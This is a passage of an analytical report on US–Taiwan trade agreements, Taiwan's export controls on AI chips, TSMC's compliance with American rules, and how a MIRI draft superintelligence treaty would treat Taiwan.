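The 2023 agreement came out of the US–Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade, talks that began in 2022. It simplified customs procedures, set standards for how officials draw up regulations, and committed both sides to fight corruption and help small firms. The Taipei Times reported that the agreement did not cut any tariffs.

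AIT and TECRO are the parties to the 2023 agreement. Each acts through a "designated representative", which is the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) for AIT and the Taiwanese cabinet's Office of Trade Negotiations for TECRO. A footnote gives Taiwan's WTO name.

Taiwan's cabinet approved the agreement on 29 June 2023 and planned only to file it with the legislature. The KMT demanded a proper review the same day, according to CNA's *KMT calls for Legislature review of U.S.-Taiwan trade agreement* (2023). The legislature reviewed the agreement in an extraordinary session in July. Six committees finished discussing it on 20 July and approved it unanimously on 24 July, and the full legislature approved it before the end of the month.

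The KMT supported the agreement, which it could not have stopped because the DPP then had a majority. It was more worried about the next round of talks, on labour, the environment and farming. Its caucus whip, William Tseng, wanted the cabinet to publish the details of those talks. The legislature adopted a KMT proposal that the cabinet consult legislators, outside experts and the people affected before agreeing to anything further.

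The US Congress also approved the agreement, in a law that President Joe Biden signed in August 2023. The law required congressional approval for later agreements under the initiative. The agreement entered into force on 10 December 2024, about 16 months after both legislatures had approved it.

### The investment memorandum and its chip quotas

The Trump administration used tariffs to get a broader deal. It announced a tariff of 32% on Taiwanese goods, then imposed one of 20% on 31 July 2025. Talks to lower that rate led to an investment memorandum, which AIT and TECRO signed on 15 January 2026, and then to the ART. According to Focus Taiwan, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's side, said in January that a more formal trade pact would follow within weeks.

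The memorandum deals mainly with chips. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, Taiwanese technology companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan will provide credit guarantees for at least another $250 billion. Washington wants to rebuild American chip fabrication, which fell from 37% of the world total in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024.

In return, Taiwanese chipmakers get favourable treatment under Section 232, an American law that allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. While a company is building a plant in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of these tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a plant designed to make 10,000 wafers a month, for example, the company could import 25,000 a month without these tariffs during construction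 and 15,000 afterwards.

The value of this concession depends on chip tariffs that Washington had not set when it signed and still had not decided in June 2026. Cheng wanted Taiwan's quotas and exemptions settled first and said of the tariffs, "the later the better", according to CNA's *Cheng Li-chiun Seeks Preferential Terms for Taiwanese Firms Before US Chip Tariffs* (2026).

### The tariff terms of the ART

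Under AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the United States would charge a total tariff of 15% on most Taiwanese goods, including the normal duty it charges most countries. It would add 11% to a product with a normal duty of 4%, and nothing to a product with a normal duty of 20%. Trade officials call such a rate "non-stacking". The agreement also exempts 1,735 categories of goods from the extra tariff.

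Under the ART, Taiwan would cut or remove 99% of its tariff barriers. More than 6,300 products would become duty-free as soon as the agreement took effect, including passenger cars, which are now taxed at 17.5%, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026). Tariffs on rice, chicken and oysters would not change, and some pork tariffs would halve over three years. Taiwan also plans to buy about $85 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment by the end of 2029, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. In the ART, it also resolves to spend more than 3% of its GDP on defence.

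The two sides' commitments are not equally firm. Article 7.4 lets either side add tariffs to counter unfair trade or protect its economic or national security. The United States could therefore raise its rate above 15% under another law without breaking the agreement. A side that thinks the other has broken the agreement may act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Taiwan could not take the dispute to arbitration, although it can do so under the 1971 nuclear agreement and the Pacific tuna convention.

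### Export controls and dealings with Beijing

Section 5 of the ART would tie Taiwan's security rules closely to American ones. Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to align its export controls with American controls, "particularly" the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims control over some foreign goods made with American technology. Taiwan must issue further rules to stop advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing items from reaching "covered nations", which American law defines as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

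Taiwan would have to change its law to control exports of knowledge as well as goods, and to block sales on general security grounds even when a product isn't on a control list. It would also have to enforce these controls with criminal penalties as well as fines, and screen inbound and outbound investment for security risks. If the United States restricted imports from another country for security reasons, Taiwan would have to impose equivalent restrictions on goods from countries the two sides agreed on.

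Several provisions of the ART limit what Taiwan can sign with Beijing. The United States may end the agreement and restore its tariffs if Taiwan makes a digital trade agreement with a covered nation, or a new "bilateral free trade agreement or preferential economic agreement". The Global Taiwan Institute thinks this could affect Taiwan's and Beijing's attempts to join the CPTPP, the trans-Pacific trade pact. That depends on whether "bilateral" also applies to "preferential economic agreement", which is unclear from the wording.

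Article 5.2.9, which matters more for AI, forbids Taiwan from entering agreements "involving science and technology cooperation" with the authorities of "countries of concern", especially on artificial intelligence. An agreement between Taipei and Beijing to jointly develop ways of tracking chips would probably fall under the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a treaty with many members, because Taiwan could accept the treaty's rules without cooperating directly with Beijing. Only the United States could complain of a breach, so if it wanted Taiwan in an AI treaty with the PRC, it could give written consent or amend the clause. If it did neither, Taiwanese legislators who opposed the treaty could cite the ART against it.

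### Thirteen treaties in one article

The ART would also make Taiwan follow treaties it has not been able to join. Article 3.6 lists 13 multilateral agreements on intellectual property, including the Berne Convention on copyright and the Patent Cooperation Treaty. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, administers most of them. Taiwan would have to adopt the laws and other measures needed to comply with their "substantive terms".

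Those two words exclude the provisions that Taiwan's status would complicate, such as those on accession and voting. Taiwan would take on the rules through TECRO without sending any document to a UN depositary. The United States and Taiwan could handle an AI treaty the same way, by signing a short agreement that required Taiwan to comply with the treaty's substantive terms. The legislature would still have to approve the agreement.

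This would give the United States a claim that foreign governments lack under Taiwan's human rights laws. Other members of the AI treaty would still have no claim against Taiwan, so they would have to rely on the United States to enforce the rules. Either Taiwan or the United States can end an agreement like the ART with six months' notice.

### The ruling that removed the tariffs

On 20 February 2026, eight days after the ART was signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law President Donald Trump had used for his "reciprocal" tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The ruling undid much of what Taiwan had negotiated. The ART sets the 15% rate by limiting a surcharge that Trump had created by executive order in April 2025, and the United States could no longer lawfully collect that surcharge.

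Within hours, Trump replaced it with a tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs for up to 150 days. He announced a rate of 15% for all countries, but by early March the United States was charging only 10%. Taiwanese officials had calculated that the ART's rates and exemptions would produce an average tariff of 12.33%, according to Focus Taiwan. For the moment, Taiwan appeared to face a lower tariff without the ART than with it, which would have been awkward to explain to a legislature the government did not control. In May the US Court of International Trade ruled against the Section 122 tariffs too, although only the two importers that had sued were to get refunds.

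Washington was also preparing tariffs under Section 301, which lets it respond to unfair foreign trade practices. USTR ran two investigations, one into countries that do not ban imports made with forced labour and the other into manufacturing capacity that exceeds what markets need. The American rate for Taiwan has therefore changed several times, along with its legal basis:

| Date | Tariff on Taiwanese goods | Legal basis |
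| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 20% on top of the normal duty | Emergency powers |
| February 2026 | 15% including the normal duty, agreed in the ART | Emergency powers, struck down on 20 February |
| Early March 2026 | 10%, charged to all countries | Section 122 |
| July 2026 | 10% including the normal duty, on certain goods | Section 301, forced labour |
| November 2026 | 15% including the normal duty, proposed | Section 301, excess capacity |

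The November proposal put Taiwan in the lowest tariff band, with Japan, South Korea, the European Union and Switzerland. The new tariff would not be added to the forced-labour tariff. The report listed 2,232 exemptions, more than in the ART. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, hearings begin on 25 January, and the final report should follow in January or February, according to ETTV America's *US Section 301 Tariff on Taiwan Still to Be Settled* (2026).

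### Why the cabinet has not submitted the ART

On 26 November, Cheng said the cabinet would send the ART and the text of the investment memorandum to the legislature together once the American investigation ends and Taiwan has secured the non-stacking 15% rate, Newtalk reported. The date depends on Washington, and on the American timetable it would be early 2027 at the earliest, about a year after the signing.

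The delay is probably lawful, because the Conclusion of Treaties Act sets no deadline for the cabinet to submit a signed agreement. Legislators therefore cannot use the act to force the cabinet to send them the ART.

The ART itself sets no deadline for either side to complete its internal procedures. Under Article 7.5, each side notifies the other in writing when it has completed them, and the agreement takes effect the day after the later notice.

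The cabinet has a reasonable case for waiting. If the legislature approved the ART now, Taiwan could be bound to open its markets before knowing what tariff it would face in return. Legislators might also demand changes, which would reopen talks with Washington at a bad time. But waiting keeps the legislature out of the decision for longer, and the TPP had already complained that the cabinet never briefed it during the negotiations. The Global Taiwan Institute noted in February that the memorandum's text was not yet public.

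Both governments have started to carry out parts of the deal. In June 2026 Taiwan's cabinet said it would set up a system to restrict imports linked to forced labour, after Washington proposed extra tariffs over the issue, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to restrict forced labor-linked imports after U.S. tariff proposal* (2026). The ART requires such a restriction. When Washington set the 10% rate in July, Cheng said Washington had given Taiwan credit for its forced-labour promise in the ART, SETN reported. Taiwan thus benefited from a promise its legislature had not approved. In May, Washington also announced that it would cap its tariffs on Taiwanese car parts at 15%, a benefit described in the January memorandum.

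Taiwan cannot make the larger changes this way, because its tariff cuts need legislation. Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin said on 26 November that the ART would have to take effect first and that the legislature would then have to amend the tariff law. But the ART requires most of the cuts on its first day, so Taiwan would be in breach almost immediately if the amendments stalled. The cabinet could avoid this by waiting until the law is amended before notifying Washington that Taiwan has completed its procedures.

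### What the parties say about the ART

President Lai Ching-te called the signing a "critical moment" for Taiwan's economy. The Taipei Times reported that after the court ruling he argued that the deal was still favourable, pointed out that Japan and South Korea had not reopened theirs, and asked the legislature to approve it quickly once it was submitted. DPP legislators remained optimistic in November. Chuang Jui-hsiung, the DPP caucus's secretary-general, said the ART and the memorandum had already fixed the rate at 15%, and that chipmakers producing in the United States could avoid some tariffs.

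The KMT expressed "grave concerns" the day after the signing and denied that the ART was a breakthrough. It warned that more American imports could endanger food safety, including in schools, and hurt workers in farming, livestock, car manufacturing and medicine. It promised to set up a group to supervise the review, according to Wang (2026), in *Opposition parties vow strict review of Taiwan-U.S. trade deal*.

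The Taiwan People's Party (TPP) has long supported closer economic ties with the United States and promised a "rational review". After the court ruling, its leader called for new talks. By November the party sounded angrier at Washington. Hung Yu-hsiang, a TPP caucus official, said Taiwan was buying American weapons and moving advanced chip production to the United States, while its government stayed silent when people there called Taiwan a thief (Ying, 2026, *Opposition Urges Caution over US Section 301 Report*).

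None of the three parties rejects a trade agreement with Washington in principle, and voting down the ART could lead to higher tariffs. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, thinks Washington wants to keep the deals it has made. But he warned that Trump could use Section 301, which has no maximum tariff rate, against a country whose legislature refused to approve its deal (Liao 2026, *Rejecting the US Deal Could Bring Higher Tariffs*). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, has said that the United States will respect the tariff ceilings it agreed to.

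### A president without a majority

The ART would go to a legislature that has been fighting Lai's government since 2024. That conflict can delay even essential business, such as the 2026 budget. Legislators passed it on 14 August 2026, more than seven months into the year it covers and later than any previous budget in the ROC's history. They cut about NT$48 billion from a total of roughly NT$3 trillion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan Passes This Year's Budget, the Latest in ROC History* (2026). The cut was only about 1.6%, so the delay was far more disruptive.

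On the same day, the KMT and TPP approved three referendum proposals that the cabinet would not have chosen, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan Legislature approves 3 opposition-backed referendum proposals* (2026). One was the vote on caning that the election commission later blocked. Premier Cho Jung-tai has in turn obstructed the opposition by refusing to countersign its laws. If he also refused to countersign tariff amendments that the opposition had rewritten, Taiwan could not keep its promises to Washington.

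The two sides still bargain. In late February Lai and Cho met the speaker, Han Kuo-yu of the KMT, at a New Year tea. According to a government source, Cho asked for Han's help with the budget, a law on sharing revenue with local governments, a special defence budget and the tariff agreement (the ART). Han offered to help arrange the review. But this also placed the ART alongside some of the most disputed bills in Taiwan, and legislators could trade support for one against concessions on another.

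Local elections on 28 November 2026 made both sides more cautious. The Global Taiwan Institute had predicted in February that the ART would become harder to pass as the elections approached. In the final week of the campaign, the KMT's Hsu Yu-chen accused Lai's government of caring more about the elections than the economy. The cabinet's timetable did postpone any argument over pork and other farm imports until after election day. That may have suited the DPP, but the American investigation was reason enough for the cabinet to wait.

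### Why one agreement was quick and the other stalled

Divided government does not seem to fully explain why the two agreements moved at different speeds, although the DPP had a majority in 2023 and lost it in 2024. The KMT voted for the 2023 agreement when it could have opposed it at no risk, and the delay in 2026 began before the legislature had anything to vote on. The CSSTA also failed even though the governing party had a majority.

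The agreements' contents explain more. The 2023 agreement hurt almost no one, since it cut no tariffs and left the difficult subjects for later. The ART covers those subjects, and farmers, carmakers and workers can see how it might hurt them. Limits on AI chips would be more like the ART, because they would restrict Taiwan's most important company and the opposition would want to know what Taiwan was getting in return.

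The foreign partner's law also matters. Congress passed a statute for the 2023 agreement, but the American tariff promise in the ART relied on emergency powers that a court removed a week later. That left Taiwan's government with little to show legislators in exchange for its concessions. A cabinet presenting an AI agreement would be in a stronger position if American law already secured Taiwan's benefits, such as access to American chip technology or exemption from chip tariffs. The cabinet could also brief legislators during the talks, which the KMT asked for in 2023 and the TPP said had not happened in 2026.

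## Export controls that already bind TSMC without a treaty

TSMC already follows detailed rules about which chips it may make for which customers, although no treaty binds Taiwan to them. Taiwan's economics ministry writes some of these rules under the Foreign Trade Act. The US Commerce Department writes the stricter ones, and TSMC obeys them because it depends on American machines, software and customers.

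American rules ended TSMC's sales to Huawei in 2020, but TSMC-made silicon turned up in Huawei's AI processors in 2024. Taiwan still does not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, though its government said in October 2026 that it would make them one.

### Taiwan's borrowed control list

Four groups of governments agree on which sensitive goods their members should control. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological materials, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Taiwan belongs to none of the four but bases its list on theirs, according to *Taiwan Export Control Information*, a page by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In January 2009, Taiwan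 adopted the European Union's lists of dual-use and military goods.

Taiwan can easily copy the groups' export control lists because the groups are informal and have no treaty to ratify. Each member puts the agreed lists into its own law, and Taiwan can do the same without being a member, though it has no say in what goes on them.

Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act lets the ministry require permits for "strategic high-tech commodities", Taiwan's term for controlled goods. Since January 2004, a "catch-all" rule has also required checks on who will use a product and for what, so an exporter may need a permit even for an unlisted item if it could go into weapons. In 2006 an official named Ho told the Taipei Times that Taiwan had modelled its procedures on American ones and regularly consulted the US defence and state departments about permits.

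Breaking the rules can bring up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$92,500), or both, according to the compliance website Global Sanctions. But most of the list carries no criminal penalty for exports to China. In 2012 Ma Ying-jeou's government moved to drop criminal liability for unlicensed exports there, except for 12 types of chipmaking equipment (Shih, 2012, *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*).

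In November 2026, Taiwan still listed China as a restricted destination only for those 12 types of equipment, not for chips, according to PTS News' *Legislative Hearing Discusses Amending the Trade Act* (2026). The DPP legislator Chung Chia-pin pointed out that Taiwan controls more than ten thousand items for other restricted destinations, CNA reported.

### Huawei, SMIC and the smuggling cases

The ministry also keeps a list of companies and people to whom Taiwanese firms need permission to export anything. On 10 June 2025 it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, which produces Huawei's processors in China. They were among 601 new names from China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Myanmar, which brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The ministry's trade administration said it had drawn mainly on the lists of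 the UN Security Council and "friendly countries".

Washington had told Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the PRC's military, and Lai's government now agreed, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). A PRC foreign ministry spokesperson accused the DPP of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". Taiwan's listing of Huawei changed little for TSMC, which American rules had already stopped from supplying the company. It probably mattered more to Taiwanese firms selling materials and services that those rules might not cover.

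Taiwan made its first known detentions of suspected AI chip smugglers in May 2026. Investigators believed the group had sent at least one batch of servers containing Nvidia chips to Hong Kong through Japan. Sending the servers there was not itself a crime in Taiwan, so the authorities accused the suspects of falsifying documents.

In October, Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin confirmed that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its export controls, and that sending them to China without permission would then be a crime. He gave no date, according to the Liberty Times' *Kung Confirms Illegal AI Chip Exports to China May Be Crimes* (2026). The new controls may cover every customer in China, not only blacklisted ones. Kung linked the plan to Taiwan's promises in the ART and said "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's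 *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

Some DPP legislators want harsher penalties. Their draft Article 13-2 would punish unlicensed exports of certain chips, materials and equipment to China with up to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. It would also cover goods sent through a third country. The legislature's economics committee held a hearing on the subject on 2 November.

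### What Taipei can change without a vote

The detailed rules on strategic goods are a regulation, which the ministry has amended many times by its own directive, most recently in October 2023. In November 2025 it proposed adding 18 items, including quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and gave 60 days' notice, the Taipei Times reported. The blacklist is even simpler to change. In one update the ministry added 279 names and removed seven after meetings with other agencies, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation*.

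The trade administration says the act already lets it decide which goods need a permit for which destinations, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency relaying Taiwanese press reports. If so, officials can change a list to make sending an AI chip to China a crime, much as their predecessors removed criminal penalties in 2012.

| Change | Who decides | Vote in the legislature? |
| --- | --- | --- |
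| Add a company to the blacklist | Economics ministry, after consulting other agencies | No |
| Require permits for a type of chip | Economics ministry, after public notice | No |
| Ban or control trade with a whole country on security grounds | Cabinet, on the ministry's proposal | Yes, the measure must go to the legislature within a month |
| Raise the maximum prison term | Legislative Yuan | Yes |

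The third row comes from the *Foreign Trade Act*, which requires a vote to cut off trade with a whole country, evidently because its drafters thought that decision too serious to leave to officials. A rule covering only the most valuable goods sold to that country doesn't need a vote.

Taiwan also restricts where TSMC may use its best manufacturing processes. Under a 2025 amendment to the Statute for Industrial Innovation, large or sensitive investments abroad need approval from the government, which can refuse on security grounds. Late that year officials described an "N-2" policy, under which plants abroad must stay at least two generations behind the most advanced process in Taiwan, rather than the one generation they had mentioned earlier. The cabinet can tighten or relax this policy without a vote, and it has a reason to relax it because the US government wants advanced production moved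 to Arizona.

The rules for China are tighter. The ministry decides which industries may invest there and restricts certain kinds of chip manufacturing, according to a legal summary posted on SemiWiki. Since 2022 the National Security Act has also set a prison term of 5 to 12 years for stealing "national core key technologies" for a foreign power. The official list of these technologies includes chipmaking processes of 14 nanometres and below. In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer from the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years for stealing TSMC's data. Only the legislature can change the penalties, but the cabinet decides which technologies are on the list.

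### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

An AI chip can go from a TSMC factory to a customer in Shanghai without ever entering the United States. American law can still forbid the sale through the foreign direct product rule. There are several versions of the rule, but for an AI chip made in Taiwan it works roughly like this:

1. **The tools.** The chip qualifies if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which an essential machine is. TSMC's advanced production lines all use machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so its AI chips qualify.
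2. **The chip or the buyer.** Some versions cover anything destined for named companies, such as Huawei. Another covers chips above a certain performance, whoever buys them.
3. **The destination.** The performance version applies to sales to China and some other countries, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they take delivery.
4. **The licence.** If the chip meets these tests, the seller needs a licence from BIS, which can refuse it.

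BIS measures a chip's performance mainly by multiplying its speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The newer H100 scores almost 16,000.

The United States can enforce these controls without a Taiwanese court. It can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, prosecute the people responsible, or bar the company from buying American goods. TSMC would struggle to keep its factories running without American machines and spare parts, and most of its revenue comes from North American customers.

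### How Huawei lost TSMC in 2020

The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, but TSMC kept supplying Huawei. At the time, American controls applied to a foreign-made chip mainly if enough of its value came from American parts or technology, and TSMC's chips fell below the limit.

In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and a foreign factory made with American tools. Huawei could still have bought chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to any chip made with American tools if the seller knew it was going into a Huawei product.

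TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders in May and stopped shipping to it in mid-September, when the grace period ended. Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, providing about 14% of its revenue in 2019. Taiwan's legislature did not vote on the matter, and the ministry did not add Huawei to its own blacklist until five years later.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's AI processors

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) that TSMC had made. TSMC told the US government and said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. It also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching design. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

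A 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, put the number of dies at more than two million. The 2020 rule had depended on what the manufacturer knew about its customer, so an intermediary could defeat it by hiding the buyer.

In November 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, Reuters reported. In January 2025, the department blacklisted Sophgo and issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Under the rule, a factory must presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the department's Bureau of Industry and Security trusts the chip's designer, or unless the factory or a trusted packaging firm confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be one.

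In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the dies. BIS has kept tightening the rules since. From 19 November 2026 manufacturers have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is not on BIS's approved or authorised lists, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule restricts the use of AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop customers getting round the controls by renting computers in third countries.

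The due diligence rule is a useful model for an AI agreement because it makes the factory collect information about each design before it ships the chips. But the information goes to the US government, not to an international body.

### Taiwan's place in Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to organise chip-producing countries politically. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of governments that promise to build trusted supply chains for AI and to reduce excessive dependence on others, including China. Its founding declaration is a political statement, not a treaty.

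Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica without having signed its declaration. At the launch it was a "guest contributor", alongside Canada, the EU and the OECD, according to Chen, Wu and Gorin in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*. Focus Taiwan reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said Washington did not want to duplicate its existing talks with Taipei. He asked for room to let "sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis". In January 2026 Taiwanese and American representatives signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles.

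Focus Taiwan reported that Taiwan was a "non-signatory participant" by June 2026 and that a deputy minister of digital affairs represented it at that month's summit. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands signed the declaration that week. The Stimson Center noted that American officials have hinted that Taiwan may eventually sign too. BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security* treats Taiwan's status as deliberate, since it lets Taiwan take part in the group's work without signing.

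This shows that a US-led group can let Taiwan take part when Beijing is not a member. But Pax Silica would be poorly suited to limiting AI. Nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration in June that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

### Does Taiwan enforce its own rules?

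The Economic Democracy Union, the campaign group that had warned about agreements with Beijing, thinks Taiwan's controls are far too weak and held three press conferences in the first half of 2026 to demand changes. In June it joined Chung in blaming the ministry, and four successive heads of its trade agency, for leaving open the gap that smugglers used, Newtalk reported. In July the legislature's Legal Bureau urged the government to check deals before companies make them, according to the Epoch Times.

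Kung replied in June that his ministry was already working on the law but had to consult the agencies for national security, science and finance, according to CNA's *Minister Says Work on Tighter AI Chip Controls Has Begun* (2026). He later added that wider controls would affect the industry's interests. A Taiwanese researcher suggested in August that Taipei should review companies the United States listed before 2022 rather than automatically adopt every American designation, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026).

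The critics are right about AI chips. The United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022, and four years later Taiwan, where most of them are made, still had no matching offence. Consultation between ministries does not explain such a long delay. But the missing offence matters more for small traders than for TSMC, which has a great deal to lose if it breaks American rules. Someone reselling a few servers may have no American business to protect. Even if an AI agreement required chips to be counted at TSMC, Taiwanese police and customs officers would still have to stop servers from disappearing afterwards.

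### The price of relying on Washington

Export controls are attractive mainly because they can take effect quickly. BIS filed its November 2026 rule for public inspection on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. By then, the ART had been pending for nine months without reaching Taiwan's legislature.

The US can withdraw such a rule as quickly as it made it. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share of the revenue. TSMC has to follow each change, and Taiwan's government has no vote on any of them.

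Taipei can also change its export controls on its own. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's office there, then dropped the restrictions two days later. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use chips as a weapon, but would have to respond if others harmed its interests.

This system gives Beijing no reason to limit its own AI. The controls restrict the PRC's chip supply but let American companies buy as many chips as TSMC can make, and no inspector reports to Beijing. In October 2026, according to Sputnik, Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said that efforts to hold back the mainland's technology companies were the real source of risk in the chip supply chain.

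The United States could in principle use the same export controls to carry out an agreement that Beijing had accepted. BIS would require a licence for every AI chip TSMC made, including those for American buyers, and would refuse licences above the agreed limit. It would also need other legal powers to cover chips sold inside the United States. Beijing would then rely on the US government to restrain American companies, so it would probably insist on seeing TSMC's production records or having someone it trusted check them.

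An agreement to open those records to an outside inspector would normally need a vote in Taiwan's legislature, which has had few chances to question the American rules TSMC already follows.

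## A draft superintelligence treaty and what it would ask of Taiwan

A draft treaty from November 2025 would put TSMC's AI chip production under international monitoring. It would ban the largest AI training runs and track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, to keep anyone from building superintelligence. The paper proposing the treaty suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does at its nuclear sites.

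This suggestion conflicts with the rest of the draft. Only parties may run factories that make AI chips, and Taiwan has no clear way to become a party. The draft would also give Beijing a veto over the agency that monitors TSMC. A new definition of "party" would solve the first problem, but the second is harder to solve because the veto is a large part of what the draft offers Beijing.

### A ban run by two governments

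*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence. The treaty is meant to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government is yet worried enough to agree, and they offer the text as an example for negotiators to change.

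The draft's main limit is on training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. It measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations used. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By 2025, about 30 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Companies could keep running the models they have but could not train new ones on that scale.

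An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and the PRC, would govern the agreement and could act only when both agree. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which would coordinate monitoring, and either member could veto the CTB's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect the Council might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". Taiwan has more of that leverage than almost any other state, but the PRC would have to agree to admit it.

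### What the draft requires of chip factories

Articles V to VII cover AI chips throughout their life. Under Article VI, monitoring begins when a factory makes the processor and memory, and continues through testing, packaging and sale. If monitoring is not in place, AI chip production must stop until the CTB declares the arrangements acceptable. The Council may also cap the number of AI chips made each year to prevent any country from stockpiling them and then leaving the agreement.

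Article V requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to find and register these groups, and must then give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chip. Article VII puts inspectors, cameras and power meters in these facilities to check that nobody uses the chips for banned training. Article X adds "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. The host government must open the site within 24 hours and can face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

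Scher and colleagues think factories are a practical place to start. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by the AI chips' large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) offers some independent support for this view. It compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which six would track chip production and three would inspect factories. It argues that if dangerous AI came to need far fewer chips, tracking new chips would still work but finding hidden ones would become impossible. However, it assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside legal and sovereignty problems, which are most of the difficulty in Taiwan.

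### The proposal for Taiwan

None of the fifteen articles mentions Taiwan, which appears only in the commentary on Article III. Scher and colleagues write that "Taiwan complicates our agreement concept" and that they would encourage it to follow the agreement "much as it adheres to the NPT without having signed it". Taiwan would do this through formal arrangements, or by declaring itself bound by the agreement and open to routine or challenge inspections. They suggest working out something similar to Taiwan's three-way nuclear agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

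Taipei signed and ratified the NPT before it lost its UN seat, so the claim about its signature is wrong. Binding agreements gave inspectors access to Taiwan's reactors, so the nuclear case does not show that a declaration alone would give them access to a factory.

The nuclear agreement was also unusually well timed, because the IAEA's board approved it before Beijing entered the UN. Under the draft treaty, Beijing would sit on the two-member Council from the first day and could veto a similar agreement before anyone signed it.

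MIRI has not developed the idea much since. A week after publishing the draft, it called Taiwan and the Netherlands key players because they control crucial links in the chip supply chain. Its 2026 summary mentions TSMC but not Taiwan, and no post title on the team's MIRI blog up to September 2026 mentions Taiwan.

Other designs have the same gap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of advanced AI chips to states that break an international agency's rules. The duty would fall on exporters, so if Taiwan stayed outside, the agreement would not directly bind the place where most of the chips are made.

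### How the draft's own rules shut Taiwan out

Article I allows only parties to "own or operate AI chips and manufacturing capabilities" that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If Taiwan declared itself bound without becoming a party, it would have no right to run TSMC's AI production lines, even if it admitted inspectors. Article VI would also bar parties, in nearly all cases, from selling Taiwan the machines that make AI chips. TSMC depends on Dutch and American equipment, so its factories would gradually become unusable.

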